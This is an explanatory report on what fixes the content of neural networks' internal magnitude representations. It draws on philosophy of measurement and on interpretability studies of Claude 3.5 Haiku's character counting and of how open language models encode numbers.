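# What fixes the content of a neural network's internal representations of magnitude

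## The question and the terms it needs

A mercury thermometer represents air temperature by the height of its mercury column. As the air warms, the mercury expands and rises up the tube, for example to the 20 °C mark. Philosophers of mind call the height the *vehicle* (the physical state that does the representing) and the temperature the *content* (what the vehicle represents, rightly or wrongly). The possibility of error is part of the definition. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, describes an alcohol thermometer whose column stands at 3.5 centimetres in air at 10 °C. If some alcohol escapes through a small hole in the glass, the column may reach only that height in air at 12 °C. Most people would say that the thermometer then gets the temperature wrong, not that it correctly represents a mixture of temperature and leakage.

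Trained neural networks, the programs behind current language models, also contain states that vary with quantities: the size of a number in the text, a date, a distance or, in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the number of characters so far in a line. Researchers routinely say that such a state represents the quantity. Even for the thermometer, it is harder than it looks to explain what would make such a claim true, and true of this quantity rather than another that rises and falls with it. The answer is much less clear for a neural network.

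### Four things to fix

The height of the thermometer's mercury column varies with air temperature, but it varies even more closely with the volume of the mercury, because warmth moves the column almost entirely by changing that volume. In a barometer, whose tube is built differently, the height of a mercury column represents air pressure. So something must make the thermometer's height represent temperature rather than mercury volume or air pressure. The correlation between height and temperature can't be the full explanation, because height also correlates with volume.

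The marks on the tube raise a different problem. Many household thermometers have a Celsius scale on one side of the column and a Fahrenheit scale on the other. Since 20 °C and 68 °F are the same temperature, no condition of the air could make one reading true and the other false. If anything makes this height stand for 20 °C rather than 68 °F, it has to be something about the scale.

A *magnitude* is a property that comes in amounts which people can order and often compare by ratio, such as length, duration or number of items. We can divide the content of a representation of magnitude into four parts. The *kind* is the quantity in question, such as temperature rather than volume or pressure. The *value* is the particular amount, such as how warm something is. The *scale structure* is the set of comparisons among amounts that the representation captures, which may include only greater and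 less or may extend to differences and ratios. The *unit* is the amount that counts as one, along with the choice of a zero point where the scale leaves that open. This division is the reference's own, but the ideas in it are old. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that Hermann von Helmholtz defined measurement in 1887 as finding the number, together with a unit, that expresses the value of a magnitude.

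Scale structure is the easiest part to overlook, because a vehicle can have more structure than its content. In *Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts*, Maley considers a thermometer on which a height of 33 millimetres represents 33 °C and a height of 34 millimetres represents 34 °C. The column is twice as long at 60 °C as at 30 °C, but this doubling belongs to the vehicle and is not part of the content. Zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary, and measured from absolute zero the two temperatures are about 333 and 303 kelvins, a difference of about a tenth. Maley also argues that lengths have parts that add up and temperatures do not, so ten millimetres of the column do not represent a part of the temperature.

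All four parts are easy to settle for a thermometer, because people make it to measure temperature, print degrees on it and read it accordingly. Maley assumes that the column represents temperature and explicitly sets aside what determines this. Ryder allows that a reader's understanding can determine what an instrument represents, but points out that the same explanation threatens a regress when applied to minds. If a thought needed an interpreter in order to have content, the interpreter's thoughts would need one too. The states inside a neural network don't fit neatly into either case. Engineers design the architecture and the training procedure, but nobody designs the individual states or marks them with a scale. Researchers try to work out afterwards what the states represent.

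### States inside a neural network

For a given input, each component of a neural network outputs a number called its *activation*. The activations of many components together form an *activation vector*, a point in a space with one dimension per component. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so what an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless a layer in between cancels it.

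A *feature* is a direction or region in activation space that responds to an identifiable property of the input. The literature uses the word loosely. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an online post for researchers who study how AI models work internally, quotes a 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues that uses the word both for things inside the network, connected by weights, and for things in the picture, such as the heads of dogs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) attributes this confusion to a failure to separate vehicle from content. In this report, a feature is always a vehicle. A *feature manifold* is a curve or surface in activation space along which a represented quantity varies.

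To find features, researchers train *probes*. A probe is a small model that predicts a labelled quantity from a network's activations, and a linear probe does so with a weighted sum plus a constant. Take an invented network with only two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Suppose that the vector $(h_1, h_2)$ is (1, 2) when the network has read a weather report of 10 °C, (3, 3) for a report of 20 °C and (6, 2) for 30 °C. The probe

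$$T = 4h_1 + 2h_2 + 2$$

gives all three temperatures exactly; for the report of 20 °C, the sum is 12 + 6 + 2. If a new report produces the vector (4, 4), the probe predicts 26 °C, and the experimenter checks the prediction against the report. Real probes weigh hundreds or thousands of activations and fit their labels only approximately, but the principle is the same.

Suppose the experimenter had labelled the same three reports in Fahrenheit, as 50, 68 and 86. Training would have produced $7.2h_1 + 3.6h_2 + 35.6$, which fits just as well. Both probes weight the two activations two to one, so they pick out the same direction in activation space, and the unit of each probe's output comes from the labels.

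A successful probe shows that information about a quantity is present in a form that a simple reader could use. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) stress in *Use and usability* that a probe cannot show whether the rest of the system uses that information. Correlation also leaves open what kind of content a state has, as it did with the mercury's volume. One of their examples is a type of cell in the primary visual cortex that responds to a brighter patch next to a darker one at a certain orientation. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a small element of visual texture. If carrying information were enough for representation, the cell would represent all of these at once.

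An *intervention* tests whether a network uses a state. The experimenter changes an activation during a run and checks whether the output changes. In the invented network, adding (2, 1) to the vector for the 20 °C report moves it to (5, 4), where the Celsius probe gives 30. If the network then recommends a T-shirt instead of a jacket, some later part of it, called the state's *consumer*, acts on the changed state. If the output stays the same, the probe may have picked up something the network doesn't use.

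Williams and colleagues describe a real case like this, though it concerns truth rather than magnitude. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that these probes often learned properties that merely correlated with truth in the training data. Marks and Tegmark responded with new datasets and also shifted activations along the directions their probes had identified, which made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is better evidence than a probe alone can give, but it mainly establishes that a certain state drives a certain behaviour, and identifying what the state represents is a further step.

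### Types of scale

Scale structure has a more exact treatment than the other parts of content, and it goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens. His *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by how all their numbers can be changed without losing information. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, call such a change an *admissible transformation*. Converting metres to feet is admissible for length because the feet record everything the metres did. A *scale type* is a class of scales that share the same admissible transformations, and measurement theorists use representation and uniqueness theorems to prove which type a given procedure yields. Stevens's list began with nominal scales, whose numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. Magnitudes have at least an order, which rules out nominal scales and leaves four types.

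| Scale type | Admissible transformations of a value *x* | What they preserve | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function of *x* | order | Mohs hardness of minerals, 1 to 10 |
| Interval | *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | order and ratios of differences | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | *ax*, with *a* > 0 | ratios of values as well | length in inches or centimetres |
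| Absolute | only *x* itself | the number itself | people in a room |

By the rule °F = °C × 9/5 + 32, readings of 10, 20 and 25 °C become 50, 68 and 77 °F. The first gap is twice the second on either scale (10 against 5, or 18 against 9), so that ratio is a fact about the weather. But 20 is twice 10, while 68 is only 1.36 times 50, so "twice as warm" depends on where the Celsius scale puts its zero. The zero for weight is not arbitrary, so ratios of weights are meaningful too. Suppes and Zinnes observe that "Stendhal weighed 150" has no clear empirical meaning until someone names the scale, whereas "Stendhal weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen" already has one, provided that both weights are on the same scale.

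Stevens classed counting as a ratio scale in 1946, but Suppes and Zinnes treat it as absolute, since the number of members in a collection leaves no unit or zero to choose. The difference matters for a network that tracks the characters in a line. If its state represents how many characters there are, the kind of quantity fixes the unit. But if the state represents how long the line is, a character is only one possible unit, and what fixes the unit is an open question.

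### Candidate answers, and three senses of convention

There are four families of accounts of how content gets fixed. On a *tracking account*, a state represents what it covaries with or what causes it. When Ryder's column is 3.5 centimetres high, it represents 10 °C because that height guarantees, or at least makes it likely, that the air is at 10 °C. On a *structural account*, representation rests on a structural correspondence, a mapping under which relations among vehicles preserve relations among the things represented. The column's heights represent temperatures because, across the instrument's whole range, a taller column goes with hotter air.

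On a *functional account*, a state's content depends on its role in the larger system, or on what designers, evolution or learning selected it to do. The column represents temperature because people make thermometers to indicate temperature. *Conventionalists* hold that content depends at least partly on a choice among alternatives that would have worked equally well. This height stands for 20 °C because the people who make and read thermometers use that marking, and they could have chosen another.

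In the conventionalist answer, "convention" can refer to three different choices. The most familiar is the choice of a unit. Whether people use Celsius or Fahrenheit, the metre or the inch, depends on human consensus and not on facts about nature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* describes this point as undisputed.

The code between a sender and a receiver is also a matter of choice. In a thermostat, the sensor might send a higher voltage when the room is warmer, and the switch might turn the heating on when the voltage is low. An engineer could reverse both rules, and the room would stay just as warm. Layers of a neural network are related in a similar way, since later layers read the vectors that earlier ones write.

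Finally, an interpreter chooses a description. A researcher who finds a state that changes steadily along a line of text can describe it as a count of characters, a distance from the left margin or a position in the line. In many experiments, all three descriptions will lead to the same predictions.

The three choices differ in what else has to change with them. Switching to Fahrenheit requires converting the numbers and relabelling the tube, but the mercury can stay as it is. A new code requires changing the sender and the receiver together. If an engineer reversed only the sensor's signal, the heating would come on in hot weather. A new description changes nothing in the system, which is perhaps why it is so hard to tell when a description is wrong.

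## How one language model counts the characters in a line

Emails, source code and scanned documents often have a fixed line width, so to predict such text well, a language model has to predict where each line ends. Its input is a list of integers, one per token, with no record of how many characters each token contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) explains much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line endings. The study follows a magnitude through most of the network, from its first traces to the decision it affects, so it is a good test case for claims about content.

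The data was ordinary prose with its line breaks replaced so that no line exceeded a set width. The widths ran from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. Haiku had to infer the width from the earlier lines, and by the third line it put the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

The study uses one prompt as a running example. Its lines have an unstated limit of 50 characters. Two complete lines of 49 and 47 characters are followed by the unfinished line "element with atomic number 13, also called". This line has 42 characters, which leaves 8, but the missing word, "aluminum", needs 9 with its space. Haiku correctly predicts a newline, the character that ends a line. If the prompt gives atomic number 50 instead, the missing word is "tin", which needs only 4 characters with its space, and Haiku puts it on the same line.

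The researchers began with an attribution graph, a map of which features raise or lower the activity of which others on a given prompt. In the graph for the aluminum prompt, features for the current character count and for the line width feed into features for the characters remaining. These remaining-character features combine with a feature for the planned word "aluminum" to make a newline more likely.

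### From token lengths to a count

The vectors that represent tokens before the first layer already contain information about each token's length. The model adds up these lengths mostly with *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. At each token, a head divides a total attention of 1 among that token and the ones before it. Its output is a mix of information from those tokens, weighted by the attention each one gets.

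Gurnee and colleagues describe a toy version in which a single head could count exactly. Suppose the head gives every token since the last newline an attention of 0.05 and gives the rest to the newline. The newline adds nothing to the output, and each other token adds a vector in one fixed direction, with a length of 0.05 times the token's number of characters. After "element with atomic", whose tokens have 7, 5 and 7 characters (counting spaces), the output has a length of 0.05 × 19. The output's length stays proportional to the number of characters in the line for up to 20 tokens, which together use all of the head's attention.

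Haiku's own heads are less exact. Five heads in the first layer do most of the early counting. Each attends only to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. One stays on the newline for about four tokens, while pushing the estimate towards 5 to 20 characters. Once its attention has left the newline entirely, it pushes the estimate towards 40, which is about right for eight tokens of five characters each. It also shifts the estimate down if the recent tokens have fewer than four characters and up if they have five or more.

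The other heads work in a similar way but stop attending to the newline at different points, so together they cover the whole line. The summed outputs of the five heads account for 93% of the variance in the true count (R² = 0.93). Heads in the second layer refine the estimate, and eleven heads from both layers reach an R² of 0.97. The researchers left out the MLP, the other main component of each layer, because the heads affected the count about four times as much. Haiku therefore approximates the sum of the token lengths by combining a rough number of tokens with a typical length and a correction.

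### Why the count lies on a curve

The researchers used a sparse dictionary to examine the resulting state. This is a second network trained to rebuild the first network's activations from a large stock of features, only a few of which are active at once. They found ten features, out of ten million in the dictionary, that respond smoothly to the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, and the ranges overlap, so most counts activate two features. The two features active on the word "called" in the aluminum prompt had ranges of roughly 35–55 and 45–65 characters.

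The ranges widen as the counts grow, so the code is coarser for long lines than for short ones. Dictionaries of different sizes produced features with very similar ranges, so the widening is probably not an accident of one dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues point out that number perception in animals also becomes coarser as numbers grow. They also compare the features to place cells, neurons in mammals that fire when the animal is at a particular location.

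A second way to look at the state is to average the residual stream over all tokens with the same count. This gives one vector for each count from 1 to 150. Joined in order, the vectors form a smooth, twisting curve. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which data vary most, and here the first six account for 95% of the variance among the averages. In the first three, the curve looks like a helix. A reconstruction from the ten features alone follows almost the same curve, with slight kinks where it passes a feature. Single tokens are noisier than the averages, and probes trained to identify the exact count had a typical error of about five characters.

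A linear probe on the residual stream predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the counts don't lie along a straight line. On a helix with coordinates (cos *t*, sin *t*, *t*), for example, the third coordinate gives *t* exactly, while the points wind around in the other two. A linear probe can recover the count from a coordinate like the third one, regardless of the rest of the shape.

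The extra dimensions have at least two uses. The first is resolution. If 150 counts lay along one line, with gaps wide enough to stand out from the noise, the vector for 150 would have to be enormously longer than the vector for 1. Transformers handle such differences badly, partly because they keep rescaling their vectors to similar lengths. The opposite extreme, a separate perpendicular direction for every count, would take up 150 dimensions. On a curve in six dimensions, the vectors can have similar lengths while neighbouring counts remain distinguishable. (This leaves length free for something else, and the researchers read it as the model's confidence in the count.)

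Fitting so many points into so few dimensions causes a side effect the researchers call ringing. The vector for 42 is similar to those for 41 and 43, points away from those for somewhat more distant counts, and is then more similar again to those for counts further off. The researchers got the same pattern when they simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest.

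The other use is comparison, which an attention head does by taking the dot product of two vectors. If the count and the line width were each a single number, the dot product would multiply them. A count of 48 would give 2,400 in a line of width 50 and 4,800 in a line of width 100, even though the second line has far more room left. No threshold on the product would show when a line was near its end.

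Two dimensions are already enough to fix this. Place a count *i* on a circle at the angle *ωi* and a width *k* at the angle *ωk*, where *ω* is small enough that the values don't wrap around. If the count is then rotated forward by *ωε*, the dot product of the two vectors is

$$\cos\big(\omega(k - i - \varepsilon)\big).$$

This depends only on the difference between width and count, and it is largest when exactly *ε* characters remain. Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, but it shares the essential property that a linear operation can slide it along itself. Gurnee and colleagues note that most tightly curved paths don't allow this.

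### Comparing the count with the width

Haiku makes the comparison in attention heads that the researchers call *boundary heads*. The newline at the end of each line has its own features that represent how wide that line was. A head attends to an earlier token when the current token's query vector has a large dot product with the earlier token's key vector. The head computes both vectors from the residual stream with learned matrices, which can rotate one curve relative to the other.

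The researchers trained one set of 150 probes for the current count and another for the line width, then compared the two sets' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the residual stream, the similarity peaked where count and width were equal, but only at about 0.25. After the directions were passed through the matrices of a boundary head, the peak rose to about 1 and moved to counts slightly smaller than the width. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern. So as a line nears its limit, the boundary head attends strongly to the previous newline. The same head works for lines of any width because only the difference between width and count matters.

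One such head would not be precise enough, because its output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku has sets of about three boundary heads with different offsets, each most sensitive over a different range of remaining characters. Their outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions on which these character counts are evenly spaced.

In the last step, the model compares the characters remaining with the length of the next word. About 90% of the way through the network, it represents these two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions. If both quantities instead added to the activation along one shared direction, having 8 characters left and needing 9 would produce the same total as having 9 left and needing 8, although the word fits only in the second case. With perpendicular directions, the two cases are different points, and a flat boundary can separate the words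 that fit from those that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues built such a boundary from three dimensions of the averaged vectors and tested it on real data. Its AUC was 0.91, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen place where a newline belongs above a randomly chosen place where none does 91% of the time. Some of the error comes from Haiku's predictions of the next word. The researchers did not work out how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

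### Interventions and illusions

The researchers used two interventions to test whether Haiku uses its states for the count and for the characters remaining. In the first, they deleted the count's subspace from an early layer's activations. For comparison, they deleted a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Deleting the count's subspace made Haiku's predictions much worse where the next token was a newline and had little effect elsewhere. Deleting the subspace for the characters remaining had the same effect.

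The other intervention replaced one count with another. At the end of the aluminum prompt, the researchers subtracted the average vector for the true count of 42 and added the average vector for some other count *c*:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{original}} - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They did this in three adjacent early layers for a range of values of *c*, and changed the previous token, "also", to keep the two counts consistent. A count of 30, for instance, would leave 20 characters, which is plenty of room for "aluminum". Swapping only the six-dimensional part of the vectors changed whether Haiku broke the line.

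The substitution is stronger evidence than the deletion, because deleting a subspace could break the behaviour merely by disturbing something the newline prediction depends on. The substitution shows that different points on the curve have different effects, and that these are the effects a different count should have. In the terms of the previous section, this is good evidence about the value but weaker evidence about the kind of quantity, because the researchers labelled the average vectors by character count before substituting them.

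The team also used their knowledge of the mechanism to disrupt it. Some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend instead to the string "@@" in git diffs, which record changes to source code. There, "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count. The team inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such meaning, without changing the length of the line. The heads still attended to it, and Haiku no longer predicted the newline correctly.

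As a control, the researchers inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same positions. Most pairs lowered the probability of a newline somewhat from its original 0.79 but usually left it as the top prediction. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly pairs common in code or used as separators, such as ">>" and "}}". Pairs that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more. The illusion also worked when the prompt asked which of two lines was shorter. Haiku's answer then depended on the length of the text after the "@@", as if the line began there.

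Gurnee and colleagues compare this to human visual illusions and suggest that Haiku misapplies something it learned from git diffs. The comparison fits if the state represents the number of characters since the last newline, because Haiku then gets that number wrong. But one could also describe the state as representing the number of characters since the last marker that starts a count. Haiku's count is then roughly right, and its mistake is treating "@@" as a marker. The experiment shows which cues set the state, and both descriptions fit that result.

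### The curve in open models

Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku's weights, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on the same model. In 2026, several groups instead looked for the same structure in models whose weights are public. The widest search is T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), by Sinii and Balagansky. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

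The models varied greatly in how well they predicted the line breaks, and size did not explain why. The largest GPT-2 model got 19.7% of the newlines right, while the much smaller Pythia-410m got 63.8%. The Gemma 2 models got 71% to 78%. T-Tech attributes the gap to differences in training data, which seems plausible, although the study did not test this.

In most of the models, the averaged activations again formed a smooth curve ordered by count. Here are the results of the linear probes, with Haiku's for comparison:

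| Model | Layer | Probe R² | Variance of the averages in the first three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 | 0.985 | not reported (95% in six) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

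For each open model, the layer used is the one where the probe did best. This was never one of the first two layers, whereas Haiku's count is already very easy to read after layer 1. The open models' curves are also flatter, with three directions accounting for about as much of the variance as six do in Haiku.

Models whose character count is easy to decode don't always predict newlines well. Pythia-160m has a higher R² than Pythia-410m but predicts only 36.1% of newlines correctly. The linear probe does poorly on Gemma-3-4B, yet every Gemma 3 model that T-Tech tested predicted at least 63.9% of newlines correctly.

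Another problem with the design is that every line had the same limit, so the characters since the last newline and the characters remaining always added up to 150. A probe that predicts one therefore predicts the other equally well. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by varying the line width, as did Hickok, Al Dalahmah and colleagues (2026) in *Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds*. Hickok and colleagues used the same widths as the Haiku study, from 15 to 150, on Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and averaged the layer 4 activations for each combination of character count and line width.

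Averaging over each combination of character count and line width produced a surface, on which a point's location depends on both. This method makes a surface the natural thing to look for, but the surface would have collapsed into a curve if width had made no difference. Hickok and colleagues could detect its edges, including those for the narrowest and widest lines. Haiku also shows traces of this mixture of count and width. Of three features that Gurnee and colleagues found for counts of about 20 to 45, one responded at every width, another responded more strongly to wide lines, and the third responded more strongly to lines that were nearly full. So the curve is partly a product of averaging over widths, and the states behind it depend on more than the count.

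T-Tech also found individual features that peak at particular counts, as in Haiku. One in Llama-3.1-8B peaks near 62 characters and one in Gemma-2-9B near 69. Such features might be artefacts of the dictionary rather than part of the network. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined eight clearly peaked features at layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B. Seven of them rose and fell with the count in the same way as a single neuron in the network, so at least in that model, most of the peaks belong to real components.

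The usual way to label a feature automatically is to have a language model write a short description of it from examples of text that activates it. T-Tech found that for these features, the descriptions often sounded plausible but missed the feature's role in tracking position. People have the same difficulty. Gurnee and colleagues, who had started with probes for the wrong quantities, saw dozens of features that seemed to be vaguely about newlines. They could tell them apart only after measuring each one on text with controlled line lengths.

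Part of the reason may be that a label describes one feature at a time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that dictionary features typically cover a curved structure in small overlapping patches, so the underlying quantity is visible only across the whole group. A feature that is active when the count is between 35 and 55 characters will appear on many different words, which makes the count hard to notice in a handful of examples.

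None of these results show that an open model uses its curve. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to move its average internal representation of each count closer to an ideal helix, without rewarding it for correct line breaks. Its average line-break error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. When the model had five or more earlier lines to go by, the two methods' errors differed by no more than about 0.4 characters.

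Training the helix improves the line breaks, which is good evidence that the two are connected. But when Todd and colleagues copied the sharpened geometry from a trained model into the original one, the line breaks did not improve. Training towards the helix must also have changed something outside it. This suggests that an imprecise curve is not the main cause of Llama's mistakes. It doesn't contradict the substitution experiment in Haiku, which changed the count but not its precision. These studies cover models as recent as Gemma 3 and Qwen3, but none tests a Claude model newer than 3.5 Haiku.

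### Characters, columns or token lengths

Everyone in this literature calls the quantity a character count, which fits the text they used, but so do at least two other descriptions. One is the width of the line. In a monospaced font, such as those in most code editors, every character is equally wide, so a line of 42 letters and spaces takes up 42 columns on the screen. Haiku's state could therefore represent the line's width instead of its number of characters. The substitution experiment can't distinguish between the two, because the average vector for 30 characters is also the average vector for 30 columns.

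In other kinds of text, the number of characters in a line doesn't always match its width in columns. A Chinese character usually takes up two columns in a terminal, and an accent stored as a separate character takes up none. A line of 21 Chinese characters therefore has half as many characters as the last line of the aluminum prompt but the same width. Gurnee and colleagues mention in a footnote that a model could also infer that a document originally used a font with letters of different widths, and then use pixels instead of characters to predict the line breaks.

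The remaining description is based on how Haiku computes the state. Its attention heads combine stored information about token lengths with a rough token count and never receive the characters themselves, so perhaps the state represents the sum of those stored lengths. If Haiku stored the wrong length for a rare token, the state would give the wrong character count but still match the sum of stored lengths.

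Some of Haiku's tokens have no width, such as one that marks the next letter as a capital. A line with many capitals would therefore test how far the count depends on the number of tokens, because these markers add tokens without adding characters. If Haiku broke such a line too early, that would suggest that its heads were partly counting tokens. But someone who thinks the state represents the number of characters could call the result a miscount, and how Haiku later uses the state may not settle which description is right.

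## Four readings of how language models encode numbers

Claude 3.5 Haiku has to compute a line's character count because the text doesn't state it. A numeral like "375" is already in the text, but an internal state that varies with the numeral could still represent the value 375, the three digits or just a string of characters.

Between 2024 and 2026, several groups studied how open models encode numerals, mostly in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ("7B" or "8B"). They described the encoding in four ways: numbers lie on a logarithmic scale, a linear probe can recover their values, each digit has its own circle, or each number is a combination of sine waves. These descriptions don't necessarily conflict, because each method would have missed much of what the others found.

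### Logarithmic spacing and linear probes

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave addition problems to Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The numbers had 2 to 10 digits, with 1,000 problems for each length. Linear probes on the state at a number's last digit made predictions that correlated strongly with the number, even in the first layer. Probes with an extra hidden layer did no better, so the team concluded that the models encode values linearly.

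However, the probes predicted log₂ *x*, not *x*. The team chose the logarithm because the numbers covered a wide range. On a logarithmic scale, equal steps stand for equal ratios, so 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. If a linear probe can read off the logarithm, the numbers are spaced logarithmically along the probe's direction. The word "linearly" in the title describes how the probe reads the state, and doesn't mean that 10, 20 and 30 are evenly spaced.

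The high correlations are also less impressive than they look, because with equally many numbers of each length, the number of digits alone accounts for about 99% of the variance in the logarithm. Zhu and colleagues ran a control in which the probes had to predict a random number with the same number of digits as the real one. The probes did worse at this, so the states carry more information than the number's length. But in every layer, fewer than half of the predictions of the real number came within 1% of it. A linear probe for the logarithm would miss any exact information that the model stores in another form.

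AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured the spacing directly. They took numbers from 1 to 20 and from narrow ranges around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten, and put them in prompts like "17=17, 104=104, 9=9, 998=". They recorded the model's state at the last equals sign, where it was about to repeat the number. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the states to one dimension and measured how the gaps between successive groups grew. Their index β is the ratio of each gap to the one before. Logarithmic spacing gives a β of 1, linear spacing gives 10, and values below 1 mean stronger compression than a logarithm.

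The team also used partial least squares (PLS), which receives the numbers as labels and looks for a dimension that varies with them:

| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

Without labels, the spacing is far from linear in every model but close to logarithmic in only some. (In Llama-3.1-8B the numbers were barely in order along the PCA dimension, so its β means little.) With labels, the compression is weaker in every model and disappears in Mistral-7B, although that estimate is very uncertain. The spacing therefore depends partly on how the researcher chooses the dimension.

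The PCA dimension held only 31% to 60% of the variance, so this method would miss any encoding in the rest of the state. Because the groups lay around powers of ten, larger numbers nearly always had more digits. To test the effect of length, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with random letter strings of the same lengths. In Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, the strings lined up almost as well as the numbers had, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in both, so length alone can produce what looks like a number line in these models.

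### Circles and waves

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with models' arithmetic mistakes. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. If the right answer is 833, for example, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. These errors make sense if the model stores each digit separately and sometimes gets one wrong, whereas storing a slightly noisy value should mostly produce near misses.

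To test this, they trained a separate probe for each digit. The probe maps the state onto a circle, where a digit *d* has the position

$$\big(\cos(2\pi d/10),\ \sin(2\pi d/10)\big).$$

The probes place the ten digits on a circle, with neighbouring digits 36° apart and 9 next to 0. On numbers up to 2,000 that were not in their training data, the probes got every digit right about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In other bases, the same method's accuracy was usually no more than 20%. A digit code is unsurprising in Mistral, which tokenizes numbers one digit at a time, but less expected in Llama 3, which has a single token for each number up to 999. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar circular layout in the deeper layers of Gemma, which also tokenizes numbers digit by digit.

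Levy and Geva contrast this digit code with a code for the value as a whole. When they placed all 2,000 values on one circle, their probe identified fewer than 1% of numbers. But neighbouring values on that circle are only 0.18° apart, so a state could encode a good estimate of a number's size and still fail this test. Their inputs were also numerals with no surrounding text. They acknowledge that other representations may exist alongside the digit code.

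Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied the vectors that models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families assign to the numbers 0 to 999 before the first layer. Their probe describes each number by a fixed set of sine and cosine waves with different periods, and learns to match the model's vectors to these descriptions. In nearly every model, it identified numbers left out of its training almost perfectly. It also beat probes based on a linear scale, a logarithmic scale and binary digits. Its accuracy fell to zero on shuffled or random vectors, so the probe's flexibility alone does not explain its success on the real ones.

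The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose number vectors look much less like waves. It still gets more than 99.6% of simple additions and subtractions right. Kadlčík and colleagues point out that their probe works only on models with the structure they assumed, so they can't say what this model does instead.

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), members of the same team found that the number vectors of models from all three families share the same 63 strongest frequencies. They also looked beyond the input vectors, testing six models on numbers in ordinary text, such as recipes and medical writing. A new version of the wave probe identified the numbers with over 80% accuracy in most layers; the main exceptions were at the very beginning and end of the network. The team left out models above 30 billion parameters, so these results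 don't cover OLMo 2 32B. Because both wave probes choose among 1,000 separate numbers and are scored only on exact matches, they can't show whether a model also keeps a rough estimate of size.

A wave with a period of 10 is identical to the digit circle for the last digit. A wave with a period of 100 is nearly the circle for the tens digit, but the wave moves 3.6° with every number, whereas the circle keeps 370 to 379 at one point and then moves 36° for 380. A probe that rounds its answer could recover the tens digit from either code, so the success of the digit probes doesn't show which code the model uses.

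### When a number is treated as a string

A digit code still distinguishes hundreds from tens, but a model could also treat "785" as just three characters in a row, as it should if the numeral is part of a phone number. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with the difference between the numbers' logarithms and with the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The Levenshtein distance between 100 and 200, for example, is 1.

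On average, numerical and string distance together explained 73% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 61% for numerical distance alone and 21% for string distance alone. Marking the numbers as integers or strings, as in int(785) or str(785), shifted the ratings toward the corresponding distance but did not remove the influence of the other.

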